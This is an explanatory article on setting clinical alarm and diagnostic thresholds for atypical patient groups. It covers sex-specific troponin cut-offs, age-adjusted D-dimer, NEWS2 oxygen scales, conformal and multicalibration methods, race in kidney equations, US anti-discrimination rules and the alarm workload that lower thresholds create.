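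About 13% of the women between 16 and 26 had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, as did 13% of the additional women above 26. Only 2% of women below 16 did. The risk was 14% for men whom only the new test flagged and 3% for men below their own threshold. In this trial, thresholds set at the same centile for men and women therefore corresponded to nearly equal risk.

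That may not hold elsewhere. *Sex Differences in the Prognostic Value of Circulating Biomarkers* describes patients who came to hospital with chest pain. With a common threshold on one troponin test, the rate of death, heart attack or admission for heart failure was 3.1 times as high in women above the threshold as in women below it. For men the ratio was 1.8. One would expect this gap if the common threshold is stricter for women. But the ratios were also higher in women when each sex had its own threshold, so the same centile did not carry the same relative risk for both sexes.

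### More women detected, but few treated

Finding more women with heart injury did not improve women's outcomes within a year. Among women with injury, 18% had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease before the switch, compared with 17% after it. After adjustment for other differences, the rate after the switch was 1.11 times the earlier rate (95% interval 0.92 to 1.33).

The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The switch could help mainly the additional women, who made up 29% of those with injury. If it had cut their risk by a quarter, from 13% to about 10%, the rate among all women with injury would have fallen by only one percentage point, which is within the trial's margin of error.

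Lee and colleagues think the most important explanation is that many women did not get treatment. These were the rates after the switch:

| Treatment | Women with heart injury | Men with heart injury |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray examination of the heart's arteries | 26% | 46% |
| Procedure to restore blood flow | 15% | 34% |
| Two drugs against clotting | 26% | 43% |
| New statin prescription | 16% | 26% |

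Some of the gap was appropriate, because women more often had kinds of heart damage for which these treatments have no proven benefit. But among patients with the usual kind of heart attack, doctors still restored blood flow in 35% of women and 57% of men. Age does not fully explain the gap, since younger women also received less treatment than younger men.

After the switch, the share of women who had their arteries examined rose from 18% to 26%. But the share of men also rose by 8 percentage points, from 38% to 46%, although the new thresholds added few men. Much of the rise among women may therefore have come from general changes in care. Doctors also seemed less willing to treat patients whose troponin was only slightly raised, the group that the new threshold added.

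Treatment may also work less well for some of these women. In the trial, procedures to restore blood flow were associated with a clear reduction in later heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths among men, but little or none among women. Doctors chose whom to treat, so this comparison is weak evidence about the treatment's effect. A smaller benefit for women is still plausible, because their heart attacks more often have causes other than a clot on a fatty deposit, such as a tear in the artery wall, and treatment trials have included few women.

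### The same patients after five years

Results were more encouraging in a later follow-up, *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay* (Lee, Doudesis and colleagues, 2023), which counted heart attacks and deaths from any cause over five years. Among the 1,771 patients whom only the new test flagged, 63% of those who came to hospital before the switch had one of these outcomes, compared with 54% of those who came after. The adjusted rate was 18% lower after the switch (interval 6% to 28%). Women made up 83% of these patients, but the study does not give separate results for women and men.

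Part of the improvement probably had nothing to do with the thresholds. Patients whom the old test already flagged also did better after the switch, with the share who died or had a heart attack falling from 57% to 51%. Subtracting that 6-point fall from the 9-point fall among newly flagged patients leaves about 3 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed and the new test may have helped both. When the researchers looked only at months when some hospitals had switched and others had not, the reduction among newly flagged patients remained.

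Unexpectedly, the benefit was clearest among patients whose heart damage was not due to a heart attack, especially those with another heart condition. For patients with the usual kind of heart attack, the estimated reduction was 8%, but the data were also consistent with no effect. Doctors may already have recognised many of these patients from their symptoms or heart tracing, so they would have learned little from a troponin alarm.

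Newly flagged patients stayed in hospital for a median of 51 hours after the switch, compared with 21 before. The longer stay may have given doctors time to find conditions such as heart failure or valve disease. If that is how the alarm helped, an evaluation that counted only heart-attack treatments would have missed the effect.

High-STEACS can't show how much separate thresholds achieve alone, because the test changed at the same time. CODE-MI, a Canadian trial, avoids this problem because its 30 hospitals keep their high-sensitivity test and switch women from the common threshold to a lower one. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn* lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting. *DANSPOT* (Strandkjær et al., 2024) describes a Danish trial that is introducing thresholds specific to sex and to the Danish population in 22 of the country's 23 centres. Neither trial appears to have published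 results, so it remains uncertain whether the lower threshold for women saves lives.

### What a better troponin threshold cannot fix

A lower threshold works only if the heart has already released troponin. Mills and colleagues put the sensitivity of the 99th centile at about 90% when patients arrive, but as low as 70% for those who arrive within three hours of their first symptoms. Doctors usually repeat the test for this reason, since a rising level is a better sign of a heart attack than any single reading.

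Troponin is also a poor indicator of a blocked artery that has not yet damaged the heart. Favaro (2026), in *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms*, describes Karen Humphrey, who went to hospital at 47 with a squeezing feeling in her chest and pain down her arm. Doctors told her that her troponin was too low for a heart attack. She insisted on more tests, and an X-ray examination found a 90% blockage in one artery. Favaro does not give her troponin level, so readers cannot tell whether a threshold for women would have flagged her.

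For some decisions, one threshold can serve both sexes. Emergency departments often use a very low troponin level to decide who can safely go home. MIMS's *Uniform threshold to rule out MI works well in male, female patients* (2024) reports a study in which a common limit of 5 ng/l was safe and effective. That limit is far below both 16 and 34 ng/l, so the difference between the sexes matters less. However, many people without a heart attack have more than 5 ng/l and need further tests.

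### Blood-pressure thresholds based on outcomes

Researchers can look at when members of a group begin to die more often, rather than at what is normal for the group. Su and colleagues, for example, based the revised triage scale in Taiwan on deaths and intensive care admissions among older patients. Blood pressure after an injury is another example. Paramedics have long treated a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg as a sign of dangerous blood loss, but many older people usually have high blood pressure and may be bleeding heavily at 105.

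In 2015, Joshua Brown and colleagues used a large US database of injured patients to test a blood pressure threshold of 110 for people over 65. They counted patients as needing a specialist trauma centre if, for example, they had severe injuries, needed urgent surgery or went to intensive care. Older patients with pressures between 90 and 109 had about the same odds of death as those below 90. Raising the threshold from 90 to 110 increased sensitivity from 5% to 13% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 7%.

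Suppose 200 of 1,000 injured older people need a trauma centre. The old threshold finds 10 of them with 8 false alarms, and the new one finds 26 with 56 false alarms. That is three more false alarms for each extra severe case found, which is well worth accepting when the alternative may be an untreated haemorrhage. But the new threshold still misses 174 of the 200. Blood pressure is a weak sign of serious injury in older people wherever the threshold is set, so paramedics have to rely mainly on other signs, such as the type of injury.

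In its 2021 edition, the US guideline for paramedics adopted the systolic pressure threshold of 110 for people aged 65 and over. It also added a check for a pulse higher than the systolic pressure, which would catch a patient with a pulse of 120 and a pressure of 115, whom the threshold alone would miss. The case for the change is strong, but the 2015 study applied the rule to old records, so it could not show how many people would survive because of the rule.

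### Adding points for age

Designers can make a similar change to a whole score by adding points for age. The review by Riccalton and colleagues covers this change to NEWS2, among others. Maccauro and colleagues describe a large study in which age points improved the ranking of patients.

Points for age may not belong in an alarm even if they improve the ranking of patients. If everyone over 80 got 2 extra points, an 85-year-old with normal readings would start at 2, and nurses would check the patient every four to six hours instead of every twelve. It would then take only 3 points from vital signs to trigger an urgent review, instead of 5. This would help patients whose bodies respond weakly to illness. But age predicts death partly because old people die of conditions that an urgent review can't reverse. Hospitals should therefore test both whether the score predicts death and whether the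 extra alarms find treatable illness.

### NEWS2's second oxygen scale

Some people with chronic lung disease live with low oxygen saturation, and giving them too much oxygen can cause a dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide. In a Tasmanian trial of 405 people with suspected flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), Michael Austin and colleagues (2010) compared high-flow oxygen with oxygen adjusted to keep saturation between 88% and 92%. Nine per cent of the high-flow group died, compared with 4% of the other group.

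The second oxygen scale in NEWS2 uses that target range:

| Saturation and oxygen supply | Points on the usual scale | Points on the second scale |
|---|---|---|
| 89%, breathing air | 3 | 0 |
| 85%, breathing air | 3 | 2 |
| 90%, receiving oxygen | 3 + 2 | 0 + 2 |
| 97%, receiving oxygen | 0 + 2 | 3 + 2 |

The last two rows include 2 points for receiving oxygen. A patient whose saturation is 97% on oxygen would score 2 on the usual scale and 5 on the second, enough for an urgent review. The second scale lowers the threshold for low readings and also adds points for high ones, because both can be dangerous for this group.

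The trial supports the target range but did not test the scoring scale, and researchers disagree about whether the scale improves NEWS2. In 2019, Marco Pimentel and colleagues compared NEWS and NEWS2 in about 250,000 admissions to English hospitals. NEWS2 was no better than NEWS at predicting death in patients with a record of the relevant breathing failure, and worse in patients who were only at risk of it. Also in 2019, Carlos Echevarria and colleagues found that applying the second scale to all patients admitted with flare-ups of COPD predicted death better than NEWS did and caused fewer alarms.

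Part of the disagreement may be about how to judge the scale. A low saturation can be normal for a patient and still indicate a higher risk of death, because it reflects worse lung disease. Removing the points for low saturation can therefore make predictions of death less accurate while sparing patients needless alarms and harmful oxygen. The accuracy of those predictions doesn't show whether staff gave oxygen more safely, which was a main purpose of the scale.

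A special threshold for a group is also dangerous when staff misjudge who belongs to it. If they put a patient with pneumonia but otherwise normal lungs on the second scale, a saturation of 88% scores 0 instead of 3. The Royal College of Physicians therefore reserves the scale for patients with confirmed breathing failure of this kind and requires a clinician to decide when to use it.

### A higher threshold for older people

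A group may also need a higher threshold. D-dimer is a fragment that enters the blood when a clot breaks down. Doctors use it to help rule out pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs that can be fatal. If a patient's symptoms do not make a clot very likely and D-dimer is below 500 µg/l, doctors can safely skip a scan. But D-dimer rises with age, so most older patients exceed 500 even when they have no clot, and doctors can seldom use the test to avoid scanning them.

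Researchers used past patients' results to set the threshold for people over 50 at 10 times the patient's age, which gives 800 µg/l for an 80-year-old. In 2014, Marc Righini and colleagues published a test of this rule in 19 European hospitals. Doctors did not scan patients below the age-adjusted threshold unless a clot seemed likely for other reasons, and researchers followed the patients for three months to check for missed clots.

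Adjusting the threshold for age reduced false alarms. Among 673 patients aged 75 and over whose symptoms did not make a clot very likely, the usual threshold ruled out a clot in 43 (6%), while the age-adjusted one ruled it out in 200 (30%). The extra 157 patients had no detected clots during follow-up, though the true rate of missed clots among such patients could still be almost 2% (3 divided by 157). Among patients of all ages whose results fell between the two thresholds, 1 of 331 had a clot, a rate of 0.3% with an upper limit of 1.7%.

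This is convincing evidence because the researchers followed the patients who did not set off the alarm, whom many audits leave out. Avoiding scans was also a real benefit, because they expose people to radiation and to contrast dye, which can be a problem for those with weak kidneys. But the 0.3% is a share of unflagged patients, not the share of clots that were missed. The rule is safe partly because doctors first set aside patients with a high chance of a clot, and a hospital that skipped that step could miss many more clots.

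### When better detection helps patients

| Change in threshold | What changed | Evidence of benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Maternity score | 18% of healthy readings flagged, instead of 32% to 38% on older scores | Not tested |
| Troponin in women | 42% more women with detected heart injury, partly because of a better test | No clear benefit at one year; fewer deaths or heart attacks among newly flagged patients at five |
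| Systolic pressure of 110 in injured older people | Sensitivity up from 5% to 13% | Tested only on past records |
| Triage scale for older people in Taiwan | About 10% of patients moved to the two most urgent levels | Tested only on past records |
| Second oxygen scale | No points for saturation between 88% and 92% | Good evidence for the oxygen target; disputed for the score |
| D-dimer adjusted for age | 30% of patients aged 75 and over ruled out without a scan, instead of 6% | Fewer scans, with very few missed clots |

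Lowering a threshold always flags at least as many cases as before, so a rise in detection is almost guaranteed. The number of lives it saves depends on what happens next:

lives saved = extra severe cases found × risk of death without treatment × share treated × share of deaths that treatment prevents

Suppose a new threshold finds 1,000 more severe cases, 20% of these patients would die without treatment, and treatment prevents a quarter of those deaths. Treating all of them would save 50 lives. In Scotland, 35% of women and 57% of men with the usual kind of heart attack had a procedure to restore blood flow. At those treatment rates, the same improvement in detection would save about 18 lives if the 1,000 patients were women and about 29 if they were men.

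The D-dimer rule benefits patients more directly, because a patient below the threshold avoids a scan immediately and nobody has to do anything extra. Lowering a threshold creates work for someone who may doubt that the new cases are serious. Hayes, commenting on the Scottish trial in TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, said that telling doctors a patient is at higher risk achieves little without a plan to lower that risk or find its cause. Favaro reports that doctors expect the 2026 definition to improve detection but similarly warn that health systems still have to investigate and treat women properly.

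A hospital should decide what staff will do for newly flagged patients before it changes a threshold. For women with troponin between 16 and 26 ng/l, that might mean a repeat test and a heart scan before discharge. The hospital can then record how many patients in each group got the planned response, and how quickly. Those figures are available within weeks, whereas the benefit in Scotland appeared only after years of follow-up.

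## Groups that are small, unknown or contested

Women and older people are large groups, so researchers could collect thousands of their readings before changing a threshold. Many atypical groups are harder to study. A hospital may see only a few severely ill transplant patients a year, and it may not have noticed that patients on a certain drug form a distinct group. People disagree about whether thresholds should depend on race, even when there is plenty of data.

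### Setting a threshold from a few severe cases

A hospital can set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee by ranking the scores of its past severe cases. This is one of the conformal methods, a family of statistical tools that work with any score, however crude. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, used it for cameras that watch for fire. It has four steps:

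1. Choose the highest acceptable missed-case rate, α, such as 5%.
2. Sort the scores of the group's *n* past severe cases from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate α(*n* + 1) and drop any fraction. Call the result *k*.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score and flag every case that scores at least that much.

Suppose a hospital has 39 past severe cases and accepts a missed-case rate of 5%. Since 0.05 × 40 = 2, the threshold is the second-lowest score. A 40th severely ill patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking. The alarm misses this patient only if the score is one of the two lowest, a chance of 2 in 40, or 5%. In general, the expected missed-case rate is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is never more than α.

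This argument assumes that new severe cases resemble the old ones, as if all of them had been drawn from the same pool in random order. A new sensor or a different mix of patients can break that assumption.

The method also needs a minimum number of severe cases. For a 5% target, *k* reaches 1 only with 19 cases, and the threshold is then the lowest score among them. With 18 cases, *k* is 0 and the hospital has to flag everyone. A 10% target needs 9 cases and a 1% target needs 99. Just above the minimum, the threshold can be lower than necessary. With 38 cases and a 5% target, *k* is still 1, so the expected missed-case rate is 2.6% and the hospital gets more false alarms than it would at 5%.

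Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that no method can avoid this minimum if it uses only the group's own data. Suppose nine of ten severe cases have ordinary scores and one has an extremely low score. If a hospital has seen nine of the ten, there is a one in ten chance that the low-scoring case is still to come. If the hospital has seen only the nine ordinary cases and sets a threshold suited to those ordinary scores, it will miss the tenth, so its missed-case rate could be 10% when it promised 5%. The proof concerns the worst case and does not rule out using data from other groups.

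Sandireddy's results show that a detector can meet an overall target and still miss too many cases in one group. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, one fire detector missed 17.3% of images with fire or smoke and another missed 8.4%. The ranking method, set to a 5% target, lowered the thresholds to about 0.28 and 0.42. Both detectors then missed just under 5%, with false-alarm rates of 2.3% and 1.4%, but they still missed 8.2% and 8.6% of the images that showed smoke without fire. They met the overall target only because they almost never missed images with both. Faint smoke is often the earliest sign of a fire, so these misses may matter most. A separate threshold for smoke would help, but the detectors gave some smoke images a score of zero, and catching those would mean flagging every image.

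### A guarantee that holds only on average

The 5% in this method is an average over all the sets of past cases that a hospital might have. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each set a threshold at the lowest score among their 19 severe cases. The missed-case rate would average 5% across the hospitals, but it would be above 5% at about 380 of them (0.95^19 ≈ 0.38) and above 10% at about 135.

A hospital needs 59 severe cases instead of 19 if it wants 95% confidence in its own threshold. An audit that finds no misses requires the same number.

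*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) describes the same problem in software that watches gallbladder operations and confirms when the surgeon has a clear enough view to cut safely. Calibrating the software separately for each group kept false confirmations within the set limit for every group on average. But when the researchers repeated the calibration on resampled data, 19% to 32% of the resulting systems exceeded that limit for at least one group. A stricter rule gave assurance about the particular system in use, but it confirmed only 6 of 62 adequate views in time, compared with 11. For an alarm that guards against deaths, the stricter guarantee is usually worth the drawbacks, because patients depend on the one threshold their hospital has.

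### Borrowing from larger groups

A group with four severe cases is too small for the ranking method at any useful target. Partial pooling offers a compromise by combining the group's own average with the average across all groups:

estimate = *w* × group average + (1 − *w*) × overall average

*w* = *n* / (*n* + σ²/τ²)

Here *n* is the number of severe cases in the group, σ is the standard deviation of scores within a group, and τ is the standard deviation of the true averages between groups. The group's own data count for more when it has more severe cases or when groups differ a lot.

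In the earlier bell-curve example, typical severe cases average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 1 catches 84% of them. Suppose a small group has four observed severe cases with an average of 1, and τ is 0.5. Then *w* is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, and the estimated average is 1.5. Based on that estimate, the hospital would need to lower the threshold from 1 to 0.5 to catch 84% of the group's severe cases. With 36 severe cases and the same observed average, *w* would be 0.9 and the threshold would fall to 0.1.

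If the group's true average is 1, the pooled threshold of 0.5 catches 69% of severe cases, which is more than the 50% caught at the common threshold but still short of 84%. If the four low scores were due to chance and the group is really typical, pooling keeps the false-alarm rate at 31%, instead of the 50% it would reach if the hospital relied on the four cases alone and moved the threshold to 0.

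Partial pooling lacks the ranking method's guarantee. It assumes that a small group probably resembles the others, which is a serious weakness here because an atypical group does not. The estimate is therefore biased towards the typical threshold, which makes missed cases more likely. A hospital can reduce this risk by, for example, pooling transplant patients only with other people who take drugs that suppress the immune system. It can also use the cautious end of the estimate's range. In the example, the 95% range for the average is about 0.8 to 2.2, so a cautious threshold would be about −0.2.

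### Patients who belong to several groups

An 85-year-old woman who takes a beta-blocker belongs to at least three groups. Setting a separate threshold for every combination of groups quickly becomes impossible, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, most of which will contain hardly any severe cases.

Aldirawi and Guo analyse a simpler approach that also works for alarms. The hospital sets one threshold for each of the ten groups and flags a patient who reaches the threshold of any group they belong to. Every group keeps its guarantee because the extra thresholds can only add alarms. The approach also produces more false alarms, especially for people who belong to many groups.

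Another approach is to correct the scores themselves. Correcting them one group at a time fails when groups overlap, which *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) explains with the example of a hospital risk score. Raising women's scores also changes the scores of women on beta-blockers, which may undo an earlier correction for patients on the drug.

Multicalibration deals with this by requiring calibrated scores in many overlapping groups at once. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). An algorithm starts with the existing scores and searches for a group and a score level where predictions and outcomes disagree. If 12% of the women over 80 with a score of 5% turn out to be severe cases, it raises their scores to 12%. It repeats this process until no large disagreement remains.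 Each correction makes the scores more accurate overall, so the process has to end, and the scores lose almost no predictive quality.

A hospital can then apply a single risk threshold to everyone. It may also want to limit the differences in error rates between groups. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that, for several kinds of fairness requirement, the best rule is still a threshold, adjusted by one number for each group a person belongs to. Ten groups therefore need ten numbers, rather than one for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of group membership.

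Multicalibration protects very small groups least. A common measure of its error, used in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024), adds up the errors of a group's members. If the hospital tolerates a total error of 50 cases, a group of 40 people cannot exceed that limit, even if every one of their scores is completely wrong. Multicalibration also does not make a blunted signal more informative.

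### Groups that nobody has named

All these methods require someone to list the groups. To find a group missing from the list, a hospital can look for patterns in the cases its alarm missed.

Suppose a hospital has reviewed 300 severe cases and found that the alarm missed 60. A clustering algorithm groups the 300 patients by similarity in age, medicines, complaints and readings. One cluster contains 27 patients, most of whom take a beta-blocker and have a low temperature. The alarm missed 15 of those 27 (56%) but only 45 of the other 273 (16%). The hospital should cluster all the severe cases and not just the missed ones, because the largest cluster of missed cases may only reflect the most common kind of patient.

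If a clustering algorithm produces 40 clusters of patients and a hospital tests each at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look unusual by chance. The hospital therefore has to check a cluster's missed-case rate on new patients before changing a threshold. Clustering also can't reveal a group if the records leave out what its members have in common.

A hospital can send unfamiliar cases to a person, which protects some unknown groups before anyone has been missed. It needs a measure of strangeness, such as how far a patient's details are from those of the most similar past patients. The hospital can then use the ranking argument to limit the workload. If there are 999 past patients and staff review each new patient for whom at most 19 of them were equally strange or stranger, they will review no more than about 2% of ordinary patients. The method needs data on past patients,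 but none of them have to be severe cases.

If the measure includes only vital signs, a severely ill patient with a pulse of 80 and a systolic pressure of 112 will seem typical. The measure also has to include details such as medicines, age and medical history, which can show that a normal reading comes from an unusual patient.

### When an unsure system hands over its cases

Many learned systems abstain, handing a case to a person when their confidence is low. Erik Jones and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that abstaining can widen the accuracy gap between groups, so it may not protect atypical patients.

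Letting a system abstain when it is unsure can widen the accuracy gap between groups if the system is confidently wrong about one of them. Suppose it judges 1,000 typical patients and gets 900 right. It abstains on the 200 it is least sure about, including 90 of its 100 mistakes, so its accuracy on the rest rises from 90% to about 99%. It also judges 100 atypical patients and gets 60 right. Normal readings make it confident that ill people in this group are well, and it is less sure of the severe cases it recognises because their signals are weak. When it abstains on 20 of these patients, it loses 15 correct answers and avoids only 5 mistakes. Its accuracy on the remaining 80 falls to about 56%, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 percentage points to 42.5.

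*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey that covers the work of Jones and colleagues, reports that the accuracy gap between groups before any abstention strongly indicates how much the gap will grow once the model starts abstaining. Jones and colleagues recommend first training the model to reduce its errors in whichever group it serves worst.

Under-represented groups can also be harmed when a system hands over more of their cases to humans. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that models tend to be less certain about these groups, which makes handover more likely. A human then judges the case without the model's help. This is better if an experienced clinician has time to examine the patient, but it may be worse if the case joins a long queue. A hospital should therefore measure each group's missed-case rate separately for the cases the system decides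 and the cases it hands over.

Making the system more cautious everywhere has major drawbacks. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, studied systems that decide only the cases they consider low-risk. In a test with six artificial groups, they set the threshold so that the error rate among decided cases should exceed 10% in no more than 10% of trials. The error rate exceeded 10% in none of 100 trials when the calibration and test data both included all six groups, but in 27 when they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three.

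Zhou and Wang then calculated a threshold for each known group and used the strictest one for everybody. The number of trials over the limit fell from 27 to 1, but the share of cases that the system could decide fell from 62% to 2%, so staff would have had to judge almost every case. Even the strictest threshold carries no guarantee for a group missing from the calibration data, because that group may be harder than any of the known ones.

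Their experiment with AI-generated images shows that it matters a great deal which groups are missing from the calibration data. They tested a detector of fake images on three image generators that were absent from that data. The detector never exceeded its 20% limit when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, but always exceeded it when the test included all three. An unknown group can therefore be harmless or cause a serious problem, and an average over known groups can't be used to predict which.

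### Race in the kidney equation

Even a large, well-studied group can be a controversial basis for a threshold. The best-known example is from kidney medicine, where doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. From 2009, a widely used equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had more creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function.

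In the US, patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. The factor raised a Black patient's estimate of 18 to 20.9, so that patient did not qualify. In effect, the factor lowered the threshold for Black patients from 20 to about 17.

In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. Lesley Inker and colleagues (2021), who developed it, compared estimates from the old and new equations with direct measurements. The old equation typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one typically underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Removing race therefore left errors in both groups, but it made doctors more likely to detect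 kidney disease in Black patients and less likely to detect it in others. A lower estimate can help a patient get a transplant sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a useful drug.

Inker and colleagues got better results by adding a blood test for cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. An equation that used both substances and left out race was more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between the groups.

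### For and against group labels

The main argument for using labels is that where groups really differ, ignoring the difference causes errors. The diabetes model without race underestimated risk for Asian patients, and a single troponin threshold for both sexes is too high for women. Labels are also easy to obtain, since staff usually know a patient's age and sex on arrival. For some tests, there is also good evidence about patients' outcomes, as there is for the age-adjusted D-dimer threshold.

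The case against group-specific thresholds is strongest for race, which is a social category and only a rough guide to biology. When equations for kidney function adjusted for race, a patient with one Black and one White parent had two possible estimates, 16% apart, and no biological fact could settle which to use. Differences between races can also result from unequal care or living conditions, and a threshold that includes them may make the results of neglect look normal. Even where the average difference is real, using a race-specific threshold means treating everyone in the group as average.

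That last cost is possible to calculate with the earlier blood-pressure model, again at a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose the population consists of two equal groups whose usual pressures differ on average, while the overall variation between people stays the same:

| What the nurse knows | Sensitivity if group averages differ by 10 mmHg | Sensitivity if they differ by 30 mmHg |
|---|---|---|
| Today's reading | 56% | 56% |
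| Today's reading and the patient's group | 58% | 78% |
| Today's reading and one earlier healthy reading | 88% | 88% |

A group label helps a lot only when differences between groups are large compared with differences between people in the same group. Even then, one earlier reading from the same person is more useful. If the cause of a group difference is known, measuring that cause directly is also better than using the label, as with measuring skin colour for pulse oximeters.

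A hospital should prefer to base a patient's alarm threshold on a measured cause or the patient's own baseline, and use a group label when neither is available in time. For example, staff can estimate the age of an unconscious patient without records, so a threshold based on age is reasonable until someone finds earlier readings. Thresholds based on race should meet a higher standard of proof, including evidence that they improve outcomes for the group they are supposed to protect.

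### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health-care law of 2010, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk that using these tools leads to discrimination.

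The definition covers paper flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, and the equations and calculators listed in Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. A kidney equation and a vital-signs chart would both count. The rule does not ban age, sex or race as inputs, so a hospital may still use a separate threshold for women if it can show that the threshold does not discriminate.

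The rule remained in force in July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the wider regulation that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, as a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has said it will keep enforcing the protections for race, age and disability.

Other changes have weakened the rule's practical effect. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more, whether or not anyone intended it. LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people, points out that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it will probably be harder to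 challenge an alarm merely because it misses more Black patients. HHS can still treat such a gap as evidence of intentional discrimination. HHS also removed a provision that let programmes give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups, so a race-based threshold may be legally risky even if it saves lives.

Hospitals may also find it harder to get information about their decision tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) describes a federal rule that takes effect on December 28, 2026. Under the rule, developers of certified health software will no longer have to manage the risks of decision tools or make background information about them available, including whether they use race, sex or age. Hospitals still have to identify the tools that use these inputs, so they would be wise to require the information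 in their supplier contracts.

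## Sharing out alarms among the tiers

When a hospital lowers a threshold for any group, staff have to answer the extra alarms. In most systems a first tier, such as a vital-signs score, determines which patients a nurse or doctor in the second tier will look at. Both tiers therefore have to pick up a severely ill patient before the case is escalated.

### How losses multiply

Such a patient gets the right response only if the score flags them and the clinician who answers the alarm then recognises the illness:

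overall sensitivity = first tier's sensitivity × share of flagged severe cases that the second tier recognises

If each tier catches 90% of typical severe cases and 60% of atypical ones, the two together catch 81% of the typical cases and 36% of the atypical ones. The gap grows from 30 percentage points at each tier to 45 overall.

The second tier is usually the better judge, because a clinician can examine the patient, ask questions and order a blood test. But clinicians assess only the patients whom the first tier flags. Suppose the first tier is a score that flags 60% of atypical cases, and clinicians recognise 90% of the cases they see. The hospital then catches 54%. Perfect clinicians would raise that only to 60%, while a score that flagged 90% would raise it to 81%.

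The calculation requires the second tier's success rate among patients the first tier passed on. If an auditor tests each tier separately on all severe cases and finds a 60% success rate for both, the combined rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many patients both tiers miss.

The tiers' false alarm rates also multiply, which is the reason for having two tiers. If the score flags 16% of non-severe cases and clinicians mistake a tenth of those for severe ones, only 1.6% of non-severe cases lead to unnecessary treatment. A hospital can therefore make the first tier very sensitive, as long as clinicians in the second have time to review the flagged cases.

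### How much work a lower threshold makes

The earlier bell-curve example had a shifted group, whose scores all run 1 point low, and a blunted group, whose scores barely rise with severe illness. Suppose each group has 500 non-severe members, and a hospital lowers its threshold until the alarm catches 84% of severe cases, the same share as among typical patients.

| | Shifted group | Blunted group |
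|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, before and after | 2.3%, 15.9% | 15.9%, 69.1% |
| Extra false alarms | 68 | 266 |
| Extra severe cases caught, if 5% of the group is severely ill | 9 | 14 |
| Extra false alarms per extra case | 8 | 19 |

If only 0.5% of each group were severely ill, which is closer to the rate on a general ward, the figures in the last row would be about 80 and 200.

Each change looks manageable alone, but hospitals have many atypical groups. A hospital with 20,000 typical non-severe patients, five shifted groups and five blunted ones would get about 3,630 false alarms each time it scored everyone at the common threshold. Adjusting the threshold for all ten groups would add about 1,670 more, an increase of 46%, although the groups make up only a fifth of the patients. At 15 minutes an alarm, the extra alarms would take about 420 hours of work. The blunted groups account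 for four-fifths of the increase, so it makes sense to adjust the shifted groups first and look for a better signal for the blunted ones.

A score designed for the group can sometimes catch more cases with less work. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, tested one on 511 mostly frail patients with a median age of 85 in three Belgian hospitals. GEWS uses different cut-offs from NEWS, counts how much oxygen a patient needs, and adds points for pain and agitation. At a threshold of 5 for both scores, GEWS flagged 4.4 events per 100 patient-days and NEWS flagged 3.7. Staff would have had to assess 2.0 alarms per event with GEWS and 2.7 with NEWS, or about 9 and 10 alarms per 100 patient-days.

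This is promising, but only 31 of the 348 events were deaths, transfers to intensive care or moves to palliative care. The rest were urgent treatments, and doctors may have given many of them in response to the same vital signs that the scores use.

### When staff stop trusting the alarm

People who answer many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. Alarm fatigue lowers the second tier's sensitivity for all patients, including typical ones. If a hospital raises its first tier's sensitivity from 60% to 90%, but tired staff then recognise only 60% of flagged cases instead of 90%, it still catches 54% of cases, the same as before, and staff have much more work.

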